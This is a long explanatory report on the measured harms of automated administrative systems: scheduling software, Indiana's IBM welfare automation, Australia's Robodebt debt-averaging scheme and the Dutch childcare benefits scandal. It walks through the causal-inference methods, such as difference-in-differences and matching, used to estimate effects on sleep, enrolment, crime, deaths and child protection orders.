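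The sleep result is surprisingly large. If longer notice were the only cause, nearly everyone who gained it would have had to go from sleeping badly to sleeping well. The law changed other things too, so an effect this size is possible, but it should be read with caution because Harknett and colleagues had no earlier surveys to show that Seattle and the other cities had been following the same trend. The effects were also weaker when they compared Seattle with places just outside the city. The researchers suggest that the law may have improved schedules there as well, but some other change across the region could also explain the weaker effects.

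They also estimated that if employers eliminated all six kinds of unpredictability in the survey, the share of workers sleeping well would rise from 31 to 80 percent. But the average worker experienced about three of the six, and the law reduced that average by only 0.5. The estimate assumes that a change six times as large would have six times the effect on their underlying scale, so an assessor shouldn't rely on it.

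Emeryville, a small California city, introduced a similar law in July 2017 and began issuing fines in January 2018. Ananat and colleagues recruited 96 shop and restaurant workers with children aged 2 to 7, and analysed the 78 who took part after the law began. They texted questions to each parent every day for 30 days, in three rounds. Some parents worked for businesses large enough to fall under the law, and the rest had similar jobs at smaller ones. The local branches of Subway, for instance, had too few workers to be covered.

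Surprise shifts became less common in the covered jobs, and parents had significantly less difficulty sleeping. Parents in these jobs also worked fewer days, with longer shifts and about the same total hours, so their sleep may have improved because they had more days off rather than because they knew their hours in advance. Parents also answered daily questions about whether they had lost their temper with their child and whether the child had seemed worried. Better sleep might well help with both, but the sleep result alone doesn't show that the children were better off.

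The effects of these laws vary by location. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, analysed surveys of 87,123 workers to evaluate laws in Seattle, New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Oregon. On average, the laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 percentage points, but the effect ranged from about 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, which has imposed the largest penalties. The laws had no clear effect on cancelled or on-call shifts. The study did not measure health, so the improvement in sleep among Seattle workers may not extend to workers in Philadelphia.

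The Gap experiment tested management practices, and the other studies tested laws that limit short-notice scheduling whether a program or a manager makes the schedule, so none of them tested the software. The results from Gap, Seattle and Emeryville make it likely that more predictable hours improve sleep. They don't show how much the software worsens sleep, since managers without it might also change shifts at short notice. A retailer could find out by installing the software in randomly chosen stores first and surveying staff in all its stores. Software vendors hold detailed records of shifts, but Schneider and colleagues say researchers almost never get access to them.

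### Indiana's welfare automation

In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for food aid (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Wu and Meyer (2023) studied the system's effects directly in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, using records on nearly 3 million recipients.

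The "automation" consisted of online forms, call centres and a computerized queue of tasks. The state still made the final decisions on eligibility. Previously, a local caseworker had guided each family through its application. Under the new system, callers spoke to a different operator every time, and one missing document could lead to a refusal. By early 2009, nearly 283,000 documents had been lost. Refusal letters did not identify the mistake. In its later lawsuit against IBM, Indiana described a woman who lost her benefits after missing an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had rung the call centre to explain.

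The system went live in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, with 33 of its 92 counties still using the old system, and ended the contract that December.

Simply comparing enrolment before and after would be misleading, because the recession was pushing more people to apply for help. Wu and Meyer used *difference-in-differences*, the same kind of subtraction as in Seattle. It compares the change in places that got the system with the change over the same period in places that did not. Here is an example with invented numbers for food aid:

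| | Before | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with the new system | 50,000 | 51,000 | +2% |
| Counties without it | 40,000 | 48,000 | +20% |

Enrolment rose slightly in the counties with the new system, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that automation did no harm. But if it had grown by 20 percent there too, it would have reached 60,000. The actual figure is 15 percent lower:

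Effect = (51,000 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (48,000 ÷ 40,000) − 1 = 1.02 ÷ 1.20 − 1 = −15%

The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that enrolment would have changed at the same rate in both groups of counties without the new system. The groups can differ in other ways, and the automated counties were poorer and more rural. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties because they were too different from the rest.

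Nobody can test the assumption directly, but the evidence for it here is good. Food aid enrolment had risen and fallen almost together in the two groups for 18 years, through more than one recession. Wu also reports in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* that the groups had similar trends in programmes IBM did not handle, such as Medicare, the public insurance for older people. However, the automated counties relied more on manufacturing. If the recession hit them harder as a result, more of their residents would have needed help, and the true effect of the system would be larger than the estimate.

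Wu and Meyer found that enrolment fell in all three programmes, relative to the counties that kept the old system:

| Programme | One year after the rollout | Average over three years | Six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash aid | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −3% | −2% |

Medicaid enrolment fell least, probably because recipients usually had to renew only once a year, while people on cash aid had to renew every six months. To check whether people on cash aid were also worse at coping with paperwork, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been enrolled in all three programmes before the rollout. In this group, cash aid enrolment fell by 11.5 percent over three years and Medicaid enrolment barely changed. The difference therefore had more to do with each programme's procedures than with the people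 in it.

The people the system kept from joining the food aid programme tended to be less needy than usual, while those who dropped out tended to be needier, with lower incomes and higher rates of disability. An official who looked only at the remaining recipients would have seen a slightly poorer group than before and might have concluded that the system was directing help to the right people.

### Debt, bankruptcy and crime

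Losing benefits is a direct harm of the system. To look for effects in other domains, *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress* (Tabak and Bhardwaj) compares the same counties using credit records for a 1 percent sample of US consumers and police reports to the FBI. Unpaid debts sent to collectors, bankruptcies, and crime (mainly property crime) rose in the automated counties. *Essays on applied microeconomics* (Rodrigues Silva Tabak, 2023) reports that credit scores also fell.

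This kind of evidence is missing for hiring software. It measures effects in a second domain and compares them with what happened elsewhere at the same time, so it doesn't rely on another study's estimate of how losing benefits affects debt. However, people could lose food aid, cash aid and health insurance together, so we can't tell which programme mattered. The data also cover everyone in a county, including people who never claimed benefits, so we can't tell whether the people who went bankrupt were the ones who lost benefits.

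Tennessee is a rough comparison, because in 2005 it removed many people from Medicaid but not from other benefit programs. *Reduced Medicaid Access, Increased Crime*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study that compared counties where more people lost coverage with counties where fewer did. In a county with typical exposure, violent crime rose by an estimated 20.6 percent. Both studies suggest that losing public benefits can increase crime, but an assessor couldn't use the Tennessee figure to predict what happened in Indiana, where the increase was mainly in property crime.

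### From lost coverage to deaths

The enrolment figures cannot show whether anyone in Indiana died because of the new system, and comparing death rates between counties probably couldn't either. In a county of 100,000 people with 14,000 on Medicaid, a 4 percent drop would mean 560 fewer people enrolled. If each of them faced an additional risk of death of 2 in 1,000 per year (an invented figure), there would be about one additional death a year. Around 900 people die each year in a typical American county of that size, and the total varies by far more than one from year to year.

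The alternative is to join two studies, taking the number of people who lost coverage from one and the effect of coverage on deaths from the other:

Additional deaths = people without coverage × additional risk per person per year × years without coverage

*Medicaid and Mortality* (2021), by Miller, Johnson and Wherry, provides a widely cited estimate for the second part. It compares states that opened Medicaid to more low-income adults in 2014 with states that didn't. Among people aged 55 to 64 who were likely to benefit, annual mortality fell by about 0.13 percentage points, or roughly 9 percent, in the expanding states relative to the rest.

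That figure is an average over everyone likely to benefit, including people whose insurance did not change. If only one person in ten gained coverage, and all the benefit went to them, the effect per newly insured person would be ten times as large. Multiplying Indiana's missing enrolments by 0.13 percentage points would then give a number that is far too low, even if both groups of people were otherwise the same.

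The people in the 2014 study, however, differed from those on Medicaid in Indiana when IBM took over, who were mainly families with children, disabled people and the elderly. Few children die in any year, with or without insurance. Most older people have Medicare, so losing Medicaid does not usually leave them uninsured. A smaller group, mainly disabled people and parents in late middle age, might face risks like those of the people in the study.

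Medicaid enrolment in Indiana fell mostly because fewer people joined, and Wu and Meyer found no significant rise in the number leaving. This suits the comparison in one respect, because the 2014 study also measured the effect of joining. But the people who failed to join may have been healthier than those who did. Wu and Meyer also note that hospitals and doctors have an incentive to help uninsured patients enrol. Someone who gave up on the call centre might therefore have got coverage after a heart attack, but probably too late to get the blood pressure tablets that could have prevented it.

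How long people went without coverage is even harder to establish. Enrolment was still 2 percent lower six years after the rollout, but the same people were not necessarily uninsured throughout. A steady gap of 1,000 enrolments could mean 1,000 people without coverage for six years or 12,000 people without it for six months each. The formula gives the same number of deaths for both, but six years without diabetes treatment is likely to do more damage than a six-month interruption, and Miller, Johnson and Wherry found that the benefits of expansion grew over time.

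A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose 10,000 people lose coverage for eighteen months, and each faces an additional 2 in 1,000 risk of death per year. That gives 30 additional deaths. If 6,000 of them are children with almost no additional risk, the number falls to 12. If the remaining 4,000 regain coverage after three months, it falls to 2.

The first link is uncertain as well. Wu and Meyer's estimate of the drop in Medicaid enrolment was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Neighbouring counties often received the system together and may have had other things in common, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid result was no longer statistically significant. A range for deaths in Indiana should therefore include zero. It could still help a state planning a similar system,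 because it would show that the estimated number of deaths depends mostly on who loses coverage and for how long, and the state can monitor both.

### Medicaid errors in 2026

States still use complex computer systems to decide who gets Medicaid, and eligible people are still being refused coverage. In *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on systems run by the consulting firm Deloitte. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman, was eligible for Medicaid, but the state refused her in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. The state reversed the decision after months of pushing. Noon is a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology, but she still wanted to give up several times.

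Pradhan and colleagues warn that errors could become more common as states change these systems to comply with President Trump's tax and domestic policy law. If states make the changes at different times, researchers could repeat the Indiana comparison. They would need monthly records of who applies, who is refused and why, and who drops out. They would also need to know how long people like Noon went without coverage and whether they skipped treatment while waiting.

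## Robodebt: did automated debt letters cause deaths?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded repayment of benefits that people had received years earlier, whereas Indiana's system stopped people from getting benefits. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some recipients died by suicide. Many people online have since claimed that the scheme killed more than 2,000.

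### How averaging created debts

People on Australian benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount. The tax office had figures from employers, often only a total for the year. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures to find files worth checking. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details before deciding that someone owed money. A royal commission later investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview.

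Robodebt replaced most of this with software. The department wrote to people whose figures didn't match and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software recalculated their benefits as if they had earned that total in equal fortnightly amounts over the period.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients keep all of it if they earn up to $150, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. (These amounts are invented.) A woman works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, with no earnings. She receives $6,500 and is entitled to all of it. The software sees only her yearly earnings of $26,000:

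Averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Recalculated benefit = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75 a fortnight

Debt = 13 × ($500 − $75) = $5,525

She owes nothing, but the department would demand $5,525 and could add a 10 percent penalty. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for people who move in and out of work, because it counts some of the wages from the months when they had a job as income in the months when they needed help.

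This was a simple rule that anyone with a calculator could have applied, not machine learning. The department needed software because there were so many cases. Information Age reports that the plan called for 867,000 reviews over three years, when the department had staff for fewer than 30,000 a year.

The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the recipient. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

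### What the figure of 2,030 counts

*No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* (McCutchan, 2023) traced the claim to an answer the department gave the Senate. Between July 2016 and October 2018, the department sent about 925,000 of the first letters, which asked about income and did not yet demand money. By the end of that period, 2,030 recipients had died. The department had classified 663 of them as vulnerable, a label that covers homelessness, domestic violence and mental illness, among other things. It did not record causes of death.

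The 2,030 therefore include people who died of cancer or in road accidents. Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that about 6,500 people died by suicide in Australia over the same period. She said Robodebt was unlikely to have caused almost a third of those deaths, but she did not doubt that it had led to some.

Of those who died, 812 had later received a debt notice. This figure is no better as an estimate of the deaths the scheme caused, because it also covers every cause of death and leaves out anyone who died in distress over the first letter. We can't learn much by comparing the 812 with the other 1,218 either, because people had to live long enough after the first letter to receive a debt notice.

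### How many would have died anyway

In any group of 925,000 adults, some will die within a year or two. The number to expect is:

Expected deaths = people × deaths per person per year × years since the letter

The table below treats every letter as going to a different person. The age split is a guess, and the death rates are round numbers that roughly match Australian rates at the time. A proper estimate would use the recipients' actual ages and the official death rates for each year of age.

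| Age | People | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Expected deaths in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 462,500 | 0.5 | 231 |
| 35–49 | 277,500 | 1.3 | 361 |
| 50–64 | 185,000 | 4 | 740 |
| Total | 925,000 | 1.4 | 1,332 |

We next need the average time between the letter and the end of October 2018. The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, about 25 months earlier. If it spread the 925,000 letters evenly over those months, the average would be 12.5 months, and we would expect about 1,390 deaths. If it instead sent 20,000 a week until it finished, which would have taken 46 weeks, the average would be almost 20 months, and we would expect about 2,190 deaths. So the actual figure of 2,030 could be 640 more than expected or 160 fewer, depending only on when the letters went out.

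The other assumptions matter as much. People who have been on benefits tend to be in worse health than the general population. If their death rate was 63 percent higher, as Roelfs and colleagues found for unemployed people, the lower estimate would rise from 1,390 to about 2,270, whether or not unemployment caused the difference. But 63 percent may be too high for this group, because the letters went to people with wages on record, and many had probably returned to work.

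Other corrections would lower the estimate of 1,390 expected deaths. Some people may have received more than one letter, and if the 925,000 letters went to 700,000 people, the estimate would fall to about 1,050. If instead 65 percent of recipients were under 35 and only 10 percent were over 50, it would fall to about 1,010. Combining the assumptions that lower the estimate gives fewer than 800 expected deaths, and combining those that raise it gives more than 3,500. The total of 2,030 falls within this range, so it is not evidence either way about whether the scheme caused deaths.

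Deaths among younger people might be more informative, since fewer of them die of disease. Pearls and Irritations' *The life and times of Robodebt and its victims* cites a report by the broadcaster ABC that roughly a fifth of those who died were under 35, or about 400 people. Based on the table, we would expect between 240 and 380, depending on when the letters went out. This looks a little like an excess, but it disappears if 60 percent of the recipients were under 35 and most of the letters went out early.

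### What a real test would need

Even if we knew the expected number of deaths exactly, random variation would hide a small effect. If researchers expect 2,000 deaths, any total from about 1,910 to 2,090 is consistent with chance. The scheme could have caused 50 deaths without pushing the total outside that range.

Counting only suicides would make an effect easier to see. Pirkis's figure implies about 15 suicides a year per 100,000 adults, so we would expect around 140 among 925,000 people over 12.5 months, give or take 23. That number would be higher if people on benefits were already at greater risk. Fifty additional suicides would stand out against 140, but 20 would not. A study could therefore accurately report "no significant increase" even if 20 people had died because of the scheme.

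A researcher would need the dates of each person's letters, debt notices and calls from collectors, as well as the person's age, sex, medical history and time on benefits. The researcher would then link these to the date and cause of any death. The department had the dates of the letters, notices and calls, and Australia registers causes of death.

The study would also need a comparison group. The department sent its letters in batches, so researchers could compare people who had already received one with people whose records also showed a discrepancy but whose letters came later. This works only if the order in which letters were sent had little to do with health. If the department held back letters to people it considered vulnerable, the first recipients would have been healthier than the rest, and the comparison would understate the harm. A second comparison, between people with false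 debts and people with real debts of the same size, would help show whether the harm came from the errors or from the demands for money.

Shepparton News reported that the commission's senior lawyer, Justin Greggery, planned to check whether departmental data could show how many people linked to the scheme had died by suicide. The final report gave no number and said it was "difficult to see how such information could be reliably gathered". A list of individual cases would probably have been hard to compile reliably, but linked records could still have shown whether there were more suicides than expected.

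### From a group to one person

Suppose such a study had found 175 suicides where it expected 140. The relative risk (RR) would be 175 ÷ 140 = 1.25. The *attributable fraction* is the share of deaths in the exposed group that would not have happened without the exposure:

Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%

That is 35 of the 175 deaths. The study could not identify which 35, so without knowing more about any one person who died, we would put the chance that the scheme caused their death at 20 percent.

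In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some courts, mainly in American cases about drugs and chemicals, have used a relative risk of 2 as a rule of thumb, because the attributable fraction passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes 2. If a court applied this rule strictly to the example, all 175 families would lose, although 35 of the deaths would not have happened without the scheme. Every family would win if the relative risk were 2.5, even though 40 percent of the deaths would have happened anyway.

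The fraction can also be too low. If a debt notice led someone to die in 2017 instead of early 2018, the total up to October 2018 would be the same, and the calculation would miss that death. The relative risk is also an average over everyone who got a letter. Some people cleared up the discrepancy in an afternoon, while collectors pursued others for months, so evidence about one person's circumstances can justify a much higher or lower probability.

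The royal commission relied on evidence of this kind. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission heard from the mothers of Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide aged 28 and 22. According to The New Daily (2023), the commission found that a debt collection company began pursuing Cauzzo over $17,000 about ten weeks before he died in January 2017. Collectors sent him six letters, called him 13 times and texted him. The government later reduced the debt to zero.

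The commission also knew of a third death, which appeared to have resulted from the person's first letter in 2017, before any demand for payment. It was "confident that these were not the only tragedies", but did not estimate how many others there were.

This is good evidence that the demands were frequent and came shortly before Cauzzo's death. Neither this evidence nor a study of 925,000 people could show for certain what would have happened without the demands. The commission concluded that some people had taken their own lives because of the despair the scheme caused. SBS reported that in 2020 Kathryn Campbell, then head of the Department of Social Services, had told a Senate hearing that she did not accept that there had been deaths over Robodebt. With no record of how people had died, officials had no better basis for denying that the scheme had caused any deaths than their critics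 had for claiming it had caused 2,030.

### Dividing the responsibility

Several things had to go wrong for a false debt to do this much harm. It is more useful to ask what harm fixing each one would have prevented than to assign each a percentage of the blame.

The formula produced the false amounts. If the software had only flagged discrepancies and staff had checked them with employers, the woman in the example would not have received a demand. But the department had used averaging before Robodebt, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The new and harmful decision was to treat the averaged result as proof of a debt, which an audit of the software's arithmetic alone would have missed.

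The policy was also unlawful, and officials had reason to know it from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The same demands would have caused just as much suffering under a valid law, but the government would have had to ask parliament to change the rules for benefits it had already paid, and the commission expected that politicians and the public would have resisted.

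Debt collectors repeatedly called and wrote to people about debts that had been miscalculated. They didn't create the debts, but they could have pursued people less aggressively, which would also have helped those with real debts. In Cauzzo's case, debt collection was the last documented step in the chain of events.

Officials and ministers kept the scheme going after being warned about it. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging produced. By January 2017 the press was reporting false debts and a suicide. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department dealt with those cases individually and continued the practice. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible.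 Nobody acted on the advice, and the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the scheme in 2017, knew of at least two suicides that relatives had connected to it, according to the commission's findings as quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP News reports that he asked for an investigation so he could assure Cauzzo's mother that the department had acted correctly, but he did not order a full review.

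The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the beginning of 2017. About 99,000 people had debts from averaging in the online system by late January 2017, compared with 433,000 by the end. Stopping then would have been too late for Cauzzo, but it could have spared up to about three-quarters of the total. This is an upper limit because the 99,000 figure excludes debts from the earlier pilots and manual reviews.

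On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the institution. The software let it make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but people chose the rule, removed the checks and ignored the complaints.

### Official findings and compensation

The royal commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison according to Information Age, although the royal commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption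 commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. The other investigations the royal commission recommended have also finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that Services Australia, the department's successor, record which vulnerable people a new compliance program might affect and hold off collecting disputed debts. It also recommended that a body audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It did not recommend that the agency find out whether recipients later became ill or died. Suicide Prevention Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme Submission* (2023) had proposed that all federal agencies consider suicide prevention when they develop policy.

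The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. The royal commission calculated that the scheme instead cost $565 million more than it saved, and did not try to estimate the wider costs to society. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the total, with refunds and settlements, is now more than $2.4 billion.

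A first settlement in 2021 paid $112 million. The settlement Beach approved in June 2026 provides up to $475 million more for about 125,000 registered claimants. That is roughly $3,500 each after $35 million goes to the company that funded part of the case. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. In September the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

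For the first time, people close to someone who died can claim too. They must show that a debt based on averaging "materially contributed" to the death, and that they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. The debt need not be the only cause, and the settlement sets no minimum relative risk. But the deceased must have had a debt based on averaging, so a family whose relative died after the first letter and before any such debt would apparently get nothing. The lawyers running the settlement expect to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028. Their assessments could become the most detailed record of deaths linked to Robodebt, though only of those for which someone made a claim.

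## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: did false fraud findings lead to children being taken into care?

From about 2004, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefit. Courts removed some of their children from home. The national statistics office, CBS, counted 2,090 of these children and the justice ministry 3,058, according to DutchNews.nl's *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price*, but neither total shows how many would have stayed at home without the scandal. To find out, CBS compared victims with similar families, which nobody did for Robodebt. It found no evidence that the scandal had led to more child protection orders on average. A government-appointed committee later interviewed some of the families and concluded that the scandal had played a crucial role.

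### A risk score and an all-or-nothing rule

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority used a statistical model that gave applications risk scores to help look for fraud. CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) notes that a low income raised the score, and that from January 2014 until early 2019 the model also took account of unpaid health insurance.

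The size of the debt depended on an administrative rule that could be applied without software. If staff found a fault, such as a missing signature or an underpaid parental contribution, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers €9,000. If a mother pays €800 of the remaining €1,000, she is €200 short, and the authority demands the full €9,000 back. If it decides that she acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refuses her a payment plan suited to her income.

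The model influenced which parents the authority checked, and the rule made their debts so large. If staff had picked applications at random, they would have checked different families, but a small mistake would still have cost a family a year's benefit. With a proportionate rule, the same model would have led mostly to small debts. The research on child protection measures the effect of being a victim, so we can't use it to work out how much of any harm came from the model.

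Victims differed greatly from other parents claiming the benefit. Only 29 percent were Dutch-born with two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78 percent of the others. Victims were also more likely to be single parents (48 percent against 14 percent) and to have incomes in the lowest fifth (44 percent against 11 percent). After CBS controlled for other characteristics, the odds of becoming a victim were still about nine times as high for parents of Turkish or Surinamese origin as for those of Dutch origin. Poor and single-parent families generally get more child protection orders, so a simple comparison between victims and everyone else would overstate the scandal's effect.

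### How a debt could lead to a court order

In *Het kind van de rekening* (2023), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reconstructed what happened to 20 families who received a child protection order within five years of becoming victims of the benefits scandal. Inspectors read the case files and interviewed 23 parents, three children and 64 professionals. In 12 families, the court placed the children under supervision, which limits the parents' authority but lets them keep raising the children. In the other eight, children also went to live elsewhere.

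The inspectorate lists debts ranging from €1,000 to €80,000. The tax authority wanted the money within six weeks, and interest and bailiffs' fees soon increased the debts. Many families also lost access to other benefits they lived on. The stress caused or worsened mental illness and conflict at home, and left parents less able to support their children. Social workers offered help, but it often stalled, partly because these parents no longer trusted the government. Child protection staff then asked the court to step in.

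The inspectorate concluded that the scandal had played a role, small or large, in 17 of the 20 cases. Money problems were never the only reason, and at least 14 families had been vulnerable beforehand, for example because of a difficult divorce or a mental illness. In two of the three cases where the inspectorate did not find such a role, the parents had been able to repay at once. This fits the idea that unaffordable debts caused the harm, although two families are weak evidence.

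The inspectorate could not establish whether these families would have had orders without the scandal. Because it selected only families with orders, it also can't tell from its sample how often a false debt leads to one.

Court files are even less informative about this. For *De weging van schulden bij uithuisplaatsingen* (2025), researchers working for the Dutch judiciary read the files of 397 children whom courts had removed from home. Judges never gave money problems as the only reason, and other reasons were more prominent. But if debt makes a mother depressed and she can no longer cope, the judge will write about the depression. The researchers acknowledge they could not trace such indirect effects, or tell whether some children had left home before their parents became victims.

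Officials may also have misread the effects of poverty. According to the same report, child protection agencies now accept that they mistook signs of money trouble, such as mattresses on the floor or a lack of toys, for signs of bad parenting. In those cases, the debt would have contributed to the removal without appearing in the judgment.

### How CBS compared the families

CBS began with everyone whom the government's compensation office had registered as a victim, and lost most of them along the way:

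| Requirement | Victims remaining |
|---|---|
| Registered by 1 July 2022 | More than 25,000 |
| File fully reviewed | About 7,500 |
| Became a victim between 2012 and 2018 | 4,885 |
| Received childcare benefit that year or in the previous five | 4,100 |

To separate "before" from "after", CBS needed the date of the authority's first wrongful correction, which only a full review established. Its child protection records ran from 2011 to 2021, so it could follow people for one year before and three years after only if they became victims between 2012 and 2018. It dropped the last group because it could not find suitable parents to compare them with.

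CBS measured whether any child who had lived in the household the year before was subject to a child protection order. It made a broad comparison between victims and about 1.26 million people who had received the benefit in the same years but were not registered as victims. In any given year, fewer than 1 percent of the comparison group's households had an order, compared with around 3 percent of victims' households. The gap already existed in the year before the false debts, so the debts could not have created it.

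CBS then used *matching*, which means picking, for each victim, someone similar who was not a victim. It considered ten characteristics, including origin, income, education, unpaid health insurance, use of mental health care and whether the police had registered anyone in the household as a suspect. Their categories give more than 190,000 possible combinations, too many to find an exact double for everyone. CBS therefore combined the characteristics into a *propensity score*:

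Propensity score = probability of becoming a victim, given a person's characteristics

For each victim, it chose the person with the closest score among those with the same origin, number of children and starting year. Two people can have the same score for different reasons, such as a low income or unpaid insurance, so a victim and their match may not look alike. As groups, though, the victims and their matches did not differ significantly in any of the characteristics used.

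These percentages follow from the estimates in CBS's annex:

| | Order in the year before | Order at any time in the three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6% | 4.0% | +1.4 points |
| Matched families | 2.7% | 4.0% | +1.3 points |

Both groups' figures rise at least partly because the second column covers three years and the first covers only one. The estimated effect of the scandal is the difference between the two increases, which is 0.1 percentage points. This is the same difference-in-differences method used for Indiana.

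### How large an effect CBS could have missed

The estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.1 to +1.3. About 164 of the 4,100 victims' households had an order in the three years after. At the top of the interval, the scandal would account for about 53 of those, or nearly a third. If the comparison is fair, the scandal did not cause most of these orders, but it could have caused a substantial minority.

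The study was likely to detect only a large effect. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect had to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.7 percentage points. An effect that size would mean the scandal raised the share of households with an order from 3.9 to 5.6 percent, an increase of more than two-fifths.

The interval may be somewhat too wide. CBS treated the figures from before and after as if they came from different families, but courts often extend orders from one year to the next, so the same families can appear in both periods. Ignoring that overlap usually makes standard errors too large, although CBS warns that it can make them too small.

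CBS also checked poor families, single parents and people of different origins separately, and found no significant effect in any group. These checks were even weaker, with standard errors of about 1.1 or 1.2 points for the differences between groups.

CBS's summary was originally headed "Being a victim does not increase the chance of child protection orders". Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, repeated that conclusion to parliament. In January 2023 CBS changed the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2023) adopted the new wording. The findings had not changed, but CBS was right to correct the heading because the interval is consistent with a real increase.

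CBS did not know how much each victim owed, but it suspected that a €50,000 debt might do damage that a €1,500 debt would not. If, for example, the debts harmed only the worst-affected tenth of families, raising their risk of an order from 4 to 9 percent, there would be about 20 additional orders among those 410 families. The average for all 4,100 would rise by only half a percentage point, well within the interval.

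CBS also could not study removals separately with the data it had. An order can mean either supervision at home or removal, so if the stress of a debt turned a case of supervision into a removal, the number of households with an order would stay the same.

### Was the comparison fair?

Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. Tax officials may have picked out parents for reasons that CBS could not see, and those parents may have been coping better or worse than their matches. It is reassuring that the two groups had similar rates of orders beforehand, but CBS compared them for only one earlier year, whereas Wu and Meyer could check 18 for Indiana.

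The timing is also uncertain. CBS counted from the first wrongful correction in the authority's system, but the family might not have felt the effects until a letter arrived or bailiffs started collecting, so CBS left out the year of the correction. Three years may still be too short for a debt to exhaust a family's savings, damage a marriage and bring the parents before a judge.

Some of the matched families probably had serious debts too. The matched families were as likely as the victims to have fallen behind on their health insurance, and the inspectorate suggests that harsh government debt collection may have harmed other families in a similar way. CBS's result would then mean only that the scandal was no worse for children than the debts similar families already had, and debt could still have harmed children in both groups.

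The matched comparison group may have included victims. CBS excluded everyone registered by July 2022, about 25,000 people, but the government eventually compensated 44,000, so those it recognised later could have been in the group. Matching makes this more likely because it selects the people who most resemble known victims.

Some parents may also have been wrongly recognized as victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) summarized an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not really victims. The government had accepted that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without warning them by letter, although records suggested that many had received one. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not know how many parents it had wrongly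 compensated without reassessing every file.

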